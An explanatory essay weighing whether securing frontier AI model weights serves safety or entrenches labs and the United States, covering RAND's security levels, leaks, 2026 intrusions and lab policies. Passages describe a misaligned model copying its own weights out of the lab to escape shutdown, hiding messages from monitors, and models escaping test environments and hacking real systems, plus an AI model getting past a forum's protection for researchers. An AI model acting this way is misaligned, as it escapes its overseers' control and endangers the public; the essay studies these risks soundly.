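# Does securing AI model weights serve safety, or entrench companies and nations?

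## What model weights are, how they are guarded and what has leaked

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. The developer stores them as a file, and anyone with that file, the model's architecture (the plan of how the numbers fit together) and suitable chips can run the model. Weight security means the measures that stop outsiders, insiders or the model itself from copying the file without permission. It matters most at frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind whose models are among the most capable. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

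People disagree about how hard frontier labs should try to keep their model weights secret. Supporters of strict protection want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile governments. Critics say it shields the profits of a few companies and the lead of the United States, and feeds the country's race with China. Both sides rely on claims about how easily a thief could take the weights and how often that has happened.

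### Why a thief would want the file

Nearly everything a developer spends on a model ends up in its weights, so a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The standard study of how to protect weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It cited a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also used an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words, four of which make about three English words). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would have paid for over 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. This is a rough calculation from 2024 figures.

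The thief also escapes the developer's control. A lab that sells access through its own servers can train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and ban customers. A stolen copy runs without the lab's filters or monitoring, and the lab cannot recall it.

Architecture and training data are valuable too, but RAND singles out the weights partly for practical reasons. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Much training data comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the lab never had sole control of it. The weights of a frontier model took up terabytes even in 2024, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file. Staff and customers need the model's answers, which a lab can supply through an interface that makes copying the weights hard.

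Large weight files help the defender because they take longer to steal. In a hypothetical example with round numbers, copying one terabyte of weights through a link capped at one megabit a second would take about 93 days, compared with a little over two hours on an ordinary gigabit line. The capped link could still carry about 125,000 characters of plain text every second, which is plenty for a research team. But a popular chatbot would need many such links, and a thief who controlled a hundred of them could copy the weights in under a day. RAND's experts argued heatedly over capping bandwidth. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

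No such trick protects algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make training cheaper or models better. In a follow-up study of these insights, RAND judged them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation, but it did not consider the problem intractable.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry and two studied insider threats. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four more used to. Such a panel knows the labs from the inside, but a critic of the security agenda could fairly point out that it also has a stake in how the labs present themselves.

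With their help RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or coercing people

To be listed, an attack needed one of three kinds of support: a documented real-world success, a judgment by most of the commenting experts that it was likely to emerge, or the word of several experts about cases that are not public. Readers have to take the last kind on trust. The experts then scored each attack's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. By these scores, eight of the 38 attacks were probably beyond the three weakest classes but within reach of states.

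Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
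| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tightly controlled access through copy-resistant interfaces, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output rate, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network cut off from the outside world, eight independent layers |

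The difference between the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, depends on how much a state cares about the target. SL4 should withstand operations that a leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 should withstand the handful to which it gives top priority.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed only on details of SL3, but they disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others believed no system could ever seriously hinder a great power's highest-priority operation. RAND itself judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community, so a lab aiming for SL5 will probably need a government partner.

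### Weights that did get out

RAND counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The clear case is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta supplied the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week a usable copy was circulating on public file-sharing networks. Nobody had to break into Meta to get it.

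The doubtful case involves Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 an unfamiliar, high-quality model appeared on a public website, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was a compressed version of an older model rather than the company's best work, which may be why RAND hedged its count.

Both leaks came through people outside the company to whom the developer had given a copy. Better security on Meta's or Mistral's own servers would not have prevented either one. Both companies also chose to release other strong models for free, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if a closed lab lost a model it meant to keep.

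### Intrusions and espionage

Early in 2023 an intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum. The intruder could read staff conversations about the company's AI technology but did not reach the servers that held its source code, TechSpot reported. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends, on the grounds that the intruder had taken no customer or partner data; it also believed that the intruder was a lone individual with no ties to a foreign power. The public learned of the breach more than a year later from the *New York Times*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee who had warned in a memo that Chinese intelligence might be able to get into the company's systems, lost his job, though OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason.

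OpenAI may well have been right about the culprit, but its main reason for keeping quiet, that no customer data was taken, is worrying. A theft of weights need not involve customer data either, so a lab that applied the same test could have a model stolen and not disclose it.

The espionage case with the fullest court record is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He stole thousands of pages of confidential material for the benefit of China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered AI chip technology and the supercomputing systems on which Google trains its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).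 Neither account mentions weights. Business Today (2026) reported that Ding had founded a company in China called Zhisuan, and that prosecutors pointed to plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform there.

In August 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, which were half of the verdict, but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He held that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Nothing at trial had tied Ding's colleagues in China to the state, according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and two years of supervised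 release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The Ding case is now weak evidence that the Chinese state steals from AI labs, but much better evidence of what an insider can take. A lab could secure its weights perfectly and still lose documents like the ones Ding took.

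Anthropic had several lapses in 2026. In March it accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Customers use that program to access the model, but its code is not part of the model. In April news broke that members of an online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had billed as too dangerous to release. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined that person's login with details from a data breach at another firm, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, is misleading, because the group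 could put questions to the model only until Anthropic cut them off, and nobody has reported that they held the weights.

Security firms carried out two further intrusions that year to show what was possible. In one, three researchers at the startup Hacktron got into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through them into the company's internal code repositories. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), the researchers' own account, dates this to July 25 and describes how they proved their access by submitting a proposed code change, to avoid reading anything sensitive. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the date as June 24. It adds that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s sources, the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets", and that OpenAI closed the hole within 14 hours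 of the tip. It does not mention weights. Hostile intruders could have stolen the algorithmic insights, which RAND considers harder to guard.

In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed limited access (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic uses (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). They reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. Anthropic says they did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it (AiSeek, 2026, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*). Neither company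 is a neutral source, since Anthropic benefits if the breach seems minor, while Cathedral benefits if it seems dramatic and has links to Elon Musk, whose own company builds rival models.

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights, and press coverage up to December 2026 does not appear to report one. The closest reported activity is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and does not require access to the weights. US agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

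It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because thefts can stay secret or go undetected. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND notes that most long-running intrusions go undetected for years. OpenAI also said nothing publicly in 2023 about its own breach. On the other hand, intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic have obtained messages, business records and access to code but, by every public account, not the weights. This is what we would expect if the weights are better protected than those other assets, though two of the intruders were researchers who had reasons to stop early.

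### How secure the labs are now

Outside estimates of labs' security are few and vague. RAND's 2024 report does not grade individual companies. It notes only that many of its experts believed many organisations already had many of the measures in place, especially the lower-level ones. RAND's follow-up on algorithmic insights is barely firmer, saying that the lower-level measures for protecting insights match industry practices that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". Together, these remarks suggest that labs are at about SL1 or SL2, with an unknown amount of progress beyond that, though this is an inference from cautious wording rather than the result of an audit.

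The intrusions of 2026 fit the low end of that range, at least for the systems around the weights. Hacktron got in through a flaw in a component of OpenAI's public forum. The component's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum still ran the unfixed version. RAND's benchmark includes prompt software updates from SL1 upwards. SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the lab, and both the Mythos users and Cathedral got in through suppliers. A lab can run a forum carelessly and still defend its weight store well, but the public cannot check the weight store.

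RAND also warned that its scores described 2024 and that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. Hacktron's researchers first tried their attack on OpenAI's forum with Claude Opus 4.8, but one of the forum's protections blocked it. According to Deutscher, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 the next day, and the new model soon found a way past the protection. A lab that left its defences unchanged would have become easier to steal from once the new model was released.

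## The case that guarding weights serves safety

### Why other safeguards depend on the weights

The core of the safety case is that one theft can permanently undo all the lab's other work against misuse. A thief who runs a stolen model elsewhere avoids the lab's filters, monitoring and bans. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

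The argument covers only closed models with dangerous abilities. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to protect, and sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that its developer has already published. In 2024 it was writing mostly about future models. By April 2026, according to *AI security*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good through their careers, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. People still dispute how much danger the public version posed.

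RAND gives two reasons for labs to guard their weights. Labs have always had a commercial reason, which is to protect intellectual property. The newer reason is public safety, and it justifies more protection because the public could lose far more from a theft than the company would. RAND therefore wants labs to plan for top-priority operations by states, which discussions of commercial security often leave out.

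Most of RAND's advice follows from this second motive. In 2024 it urged labs to start investing in security immediately, and well beyond what they had planned, in case models improved quickly over the next few years. It suggested matching protection to each model's assessed risk, and strongly protecting by default any model that looked risky but hadn't been assessed. It also wanted labs and policymakers to share a vocabulary for security, since one security team's unusual view of the threat could affect people far outside the company.

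A company acting alone cannot reach SL5, the highest security level. Nearly two years after RAND judged SL5 impossible, Anthropic (2026) still cited that judgment to show what it could not do without help. Money is part of the problem. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost about a billion dollars to carry out. Labs' limited knowledge of state attacks is probably a bigger obstacle. RAND's interviewees said that most top-end state attacks never become public. If so, a lab can hardly prepare for them without help from the agencies that know about them.

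### Models that might copy themselves out

One reason to guard weights is that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might copy its own weights to a computer outside the lab, where nobody could monitor it or shut it down. Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed this among eight ways a model could in theory cause a catastrophe, according to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*. Limiting how fast data can leave the lab's servers slows such copying, whether by a model or a spy. This reason doesn't depend on trade or rivalry, and would hold even if the world had only one AI company.

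*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others escaped internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. Three of Anthropic's incidents began when an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Neither account describes a model copying its own weights, so that danger remains a forecast, but a contractor's mistake was enough to put a model on the open internet.

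Security measures designed to stop thieves only partly protect against the model itself. A lab can keep most people away from the weights, but it has to run the model on the machines that hold them. 80,000 Hours points out that a model may have wider access to a lab's systems than any single employee, may act faster than people can intervene, and may hide messages in harmless-looking text. Systems for monitoring human staff could miss all of this.

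According to the blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, used the term "containment" to cover both theft and a model's escape, while the 2024 rewrite referred only to security. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists measures against misaligned models, including internal restrictions, code review, monitoring and tests of the models' abilities and tendencies, but that list does not mention weights. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 does cover weight security, but in a separate appendix from the one on monitoring. The risk that a model will copy itself is a good reason to guard weights, but it does not seem to have been the main reason for the company's written commitments.

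### The advice to go into security

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, took up weight security before most of the public had heard of it. In 2022 Ladish and Heim asked the movement to make it a priority in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They expected states to hack any lab that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level abilities at all kinds of tasks. They argued that good security would make it harder for incautious groups to build AGI from stolen work. It would also ease the competitive pressure on labs, presumably because a lab that expects to lose its lead to thieves is less able to slow down.

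Their post gave concrete evidence of how difficult it is to secure AI models. The paper on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had 31 authors, and an attacker could target the laptop of any developer on such a project. In 2020, a group that was probably teenagers took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates by tricking a few Twitter employees. Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team when he wrote the post, which mentions that the team was hiring. The early case for security therefore overlapped with recruitment, though that does not make the argument wrong.

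80,000 Hours now recommends working in AI security to people suited to it, and thinks it may be the best way for them to have a social impact. It cites the risks that models will be stolen or copy themselves, and adds that countries will struggle to agree on limits to AI, or a pause, if none of them can check what the others are building and running. It mainly wants people who already work in security, since it thinks they can learn the necessary AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security. The shortage is worst in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. It advises beginners to master one narrow subfield quickly or join a research fellowship.

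The drawbacks that the guide lists all fall on the worker. The work goes out of date quickly, colleagues may know too little about security to give useful feedback, and whatever a person builds may never get much use. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours warns that whoever controls a secure, well-behaved AI could use it to seize power on a global scale, and it proposes regulation and treaties as the remedy. The guide doesn't include this risk among the career's downsides, although it puts frontier companies first in its list of places to work. Critics who think weight security entrenches those companies will find no advice on how a security engineer should weigh the risk.

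### What the labs have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that ties the protection of their models to the models' dangerous abilities. Anthropic published its policy first, in September 2023, and the other two adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two differ noticeably on weight security.

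| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Security roughly at SL4 |
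| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, plus logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4 |

Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied its own ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop most attackers. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, according to a review by AI Lab Watch, a site that follows labs' safety plans. DeepMind put SL4 at the point where AI research is almost fully automated, and SL3 slightly below it. Both labs associate roughly the same degree of automation with SL4, and neither promises to reach that level. DeepMind repeatedly described its levels as recommendations, and the reviewer found nothing that would hold the company to them.

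Anthropic's promises were once firmer. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to stop scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 the company withdrew a promise to protect its existing models against distillation, on the grounds that they were not yet dangerous enough.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its ASL-3 standard was meant to stop. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic put ASL-3 into force that same month. It reasoned that the threat at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's refusals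 on almost any subject) than through theft. This may be right, but it weakens the case for guarding weights against amateurs. If jailbreaks are easier for them, stolen weights matter mostly in the hands of capable groups and states, and stopping a state takes something like SL4. The case of Linwei Ding, who took thousands of pages from Google as an ordinary employee, also seems to count against the change.

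The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause and turned SL4 from a requirement into a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, stress that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let the company lower its standards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic now starts from a lower standard and raises it if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

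At least one lab, Anthropic, openly makes its future security depend on its rivals. If it has a model that can automate AI research and no competitor is close, it will delay further work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their protections and delay if it has to. If a single competitor finds a better measure that costs about the same, Anthropic promises only a serious effort to catch up. It defends this policy by arguing that careless labs would set the pace if only the careful ones stopped.

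Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later accepted it, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other labs will copy the retreat without the published risk reports that came with it.

### Paying for other people's safety

A company's spending is easier to observe than its motives. A lab that cares only about profit will buy a security measure only if it expects the measure to save it more than it costs. Suppose that a theft would cost the lab $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that a new measure would lower the chance of theft by five percentage points. On average, the measure would save the lab $50 million and everyone else $450 million. If it costs $200 million, a purely commercial lab will turn it down, and a lab that buys it anyway is paying for other people's safety. These figures are invented, but real evidence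 of a safety motive would have to show a lab spending more on security than its own expected savings justify.

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, explains why such purchases are rare. He thinks the main drawback of security is lost speed, not the price of equipment. When fewer employees have access to the weights, some contribute less, and when teams cannot share what they know, fewer people see each problem. If the public does not find out about a theft, users and national security may suffer while the lab does not, and OpenAI's silence after its 2023 breach shows that the public may not find out for a long time. Brundage was writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, when he thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A measure that halved the speed of research was out of the question. Companies were doing as much as they thought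 competition allowed, and he did not expect that to stop a sophisticated state.

Like RAND, he thinks weights are easier to protect than algorithmic insights, so he would concentrate on the weights and give up on protecting most of the insights. He also suggests that governments and philanthropists could pay for tools that every lab could use, such as chips that protect a model's weights while it runs and published designs for secure interfaces. If he is right, weak security is little evidence of a lab's motives, because a greedy lab and a well-meaning lab in a close race would both provide less security than the public needs. Anthropic's retreat from SL4 could have come from either kind of lab.

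One detail of Anthropic's policy fits a safety motive better than a commercial one. The policy recommends securing weights against the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, but says developers inside such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. A company concerned only with trade secrets would not make this exception, since its closest competitors have the most use for its weights. But no such regime exists, so Anthropic has not yet had to relax its security toward competitors.

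In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the main purpose as improving the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. It probably hurt the company, since Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to alignment, security and related work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei said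 the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

This is the best evidence so far that a lab will give up speed for security. Amodei gave two purposes for the delay, so it is hard to say how much of it was meant to protect weights. It is also unclear whether the delay went beyond Anthropic's self-interest, because the company had listed its shares that same month and its new shareholders would suffer badly if its best model were stolen.

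Sceptics doubt that Anthropic's six-week delay sacrificed much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would set back dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The figure is small because research continues during the delay. Rojas reports that Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. But Lifland's estimate concerns the pace of dangerous AI and does not measure what Anthropic lost or what its security team gained. Six weeks could do almost nothing to slow the field and still be enough time to fix some serious security flaws. Outsiders also cannot easily rule out a suggestion by a commenter on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic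 may simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway.

The delay may even have paid for itself. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This is weak evidence, because rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had also circulated that weekend. The announcement itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), offers better evidence. It describes a "race to the top", in which responsible practices win recruits, and sometimes customers and good press, which pushes other companies to copy them. If this works as described, a costly safety measure recovers part of its cost, and a purely commercial company would buy more security than the simple test predicts. Amodei also writes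 that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times it does not.

Some critics think the motive doesn't matter, because a company can withdraw any commitment it makes voluntarily. Two months before the delay, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was worried about AI but not worried enough to put off Anthropic's stock market listing. He argued that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself, and that bank regulators get results only because they can impose serious penalties. The SL4 commitment supports his argument, since Anthropic dropped it before any model had tested it. Anthropic concedes much of this in its current policy, where it writes that the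 best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

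## The case from national advantage, and the fear of a race with China

Some supporters of weight security see no conflict between safety and national advantage. They think labs have time to be careful only while their country is ahead of its rivals, and that theft is the quickest way to lose a lead.

### A lead that buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had warned about Chinese spies, made this argument in *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted labs to guard both their weights and their algorithmic insights, starting with the insights. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would have done China little good in 2024, but he thought the labs were already working out the methods behind AGI and would leak them within 12 to 24 months. He estimated that those methods would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China,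 and guessed that US export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold.

He worried mainly about China's Ministry of State Security, but also about Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorists. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. China could put copies of it to work at once and catch up from far behind. Both countries would then rush towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He wrote that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months would leave none. With the longer lead, a country could spend an extra six months on alignment research, or use its AI to build defences against new weapons.

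Aschenbrenner had in mind protection well beyond ordinary corporate security. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in secure government-style rooms under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave their jobs. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably steal AGI weights if it made them its top priority, and that getting the chance below 10% would take something close to a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) took up that idea. It draws on a year's study of how to set up and secure a national project, and on interviews with over 100 specialists, including special forces operators and former state hackers.

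Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is the atomic bomb. In 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. A German physicist then got the same measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against, so the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed it. The story supports guarding insights more than guarding files, since Fermi withheld a single result that few people knew. Soviet spies also stole the American bomb design despite the project's secrecy.

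Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and thought leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. China has stayed competitive, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. This fits Aschenbrenner's warning, but Chinese labs may have kept up through their own research or distillation. No public evidence shows how much theft contributed.

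His forecast that AGI was close has held up better than some critics expected. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that it rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

### Anthropic's version

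In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei said his main national security fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build stronger AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. His second was that people would misuse powerful models, or that the models would be misaligned. He thought the first fear did not depend on whether anyone published the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

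Amodei proposed to keep powerful chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Weight security was not on this list, although a regulatory framework Anthropic published in June included security requirements for weights, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Chips matter more to Anthropic's position on China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Weight security supports this plan because a country that cannot train the best model could still steal it.

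In September, Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wanted any slowdown in the democracies to be "limited by the lead" over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party, as quoted in Shultz's *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (2026). In his essay, Amodei also called for stronger security at AI companies.

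Amodei kept both parts of his position in his November essay. He rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also wanted the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. These aims can be compatible. He had argued in July that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part, and he thought limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons was possible because China would benefit too.

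### What one theft does to the lead

Under Amodei's rule, labs can use their lead to slow down and work on safety. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese labs keep theirs. After four months, the lead has shrunk to four months, which would allow another eight months at half speed. If a spy then copies the American labs' newest model, China has an equally good model and the lead is gone. The American labs keep what they have learned about safety, but the rule requires them to speed up again.

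The loss of a lead through theft might be temporary, because stealing the weights doesn't give the thief more chips. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That might make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. At that rate it would gain 0.9 months of lead every month and rebuild a six-month lead in a little under seven months. Slowing down would delay the recovery, and a second theft would erase whatever lead the lab had regained.

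Parrack considers computing power the real American advantage, but calls the lead "functionally illusory" if theft or distillation can erase it overnight. He would slow AI development partly to give labs time to improve their security. Aschenbrenner wants the opposite order, with security first to protect the lead that makes slowing down possible.

Security also slows research, which reduces the lead it is meant to protect. Aschenbrenner discusses measures that would slow research by 10%, a loss of 1.2 months over a year. He argues that this is worth accepting if the alternative is having everything stolen. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that protection against top state hackers would slow research a lot, including safety research. If it halved the speed of research, the loss over a year would be six months, which is the whole lead in the example above.

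Even if its model weights are perfectly secure, America's lead over China may be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead of one or two years. But Amodei wrote in July that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. That lead would allow a delay of only a few months, so any longer delay would require a longer lead or an agreement.

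Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. On this view, secure weights are useful mainly because they would preserve the American position during the talks and if the talks failed.

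### Guarding weights from terrorists

Other writers want strong weight security without an American bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to guard the weights of the most advanced models mainly to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They compare this to controls on nuclear material, which rival powers can all support because none wants terrorists to have a bomb. They think attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, because developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a virus and the software that runs power and water systems can go unpatched for years.

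*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence between the great powers. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It therefore opposes an American national project to build superintelligence first, arguing that satellites could easily spot the project and that China would have reason to attack it whether it expected the Americans to succeed or to lose control of the superintelligence.

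This plan requires a different kind of secrecy from Aschenbrenner's. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to watch each other's projects, through espionage if necessary, and they recommend more openness about data centres. If a lab kept out every foreign spy, a rival government could become more nervous about what the lab was building. But a government can learn that a project exists without having a copy of the model, so a lab could in principle protect its weights strictly and still let inspectors see its chips and training runs.

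The two plans would need many of the same security measures. Hendrycks and colleagues note that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, so keeping weights from pariah states already requires defences against capable state hackers. Those defences would also make theft harder for China. The plans differ more over whether the government should run the project and how much rivals should be able to see.

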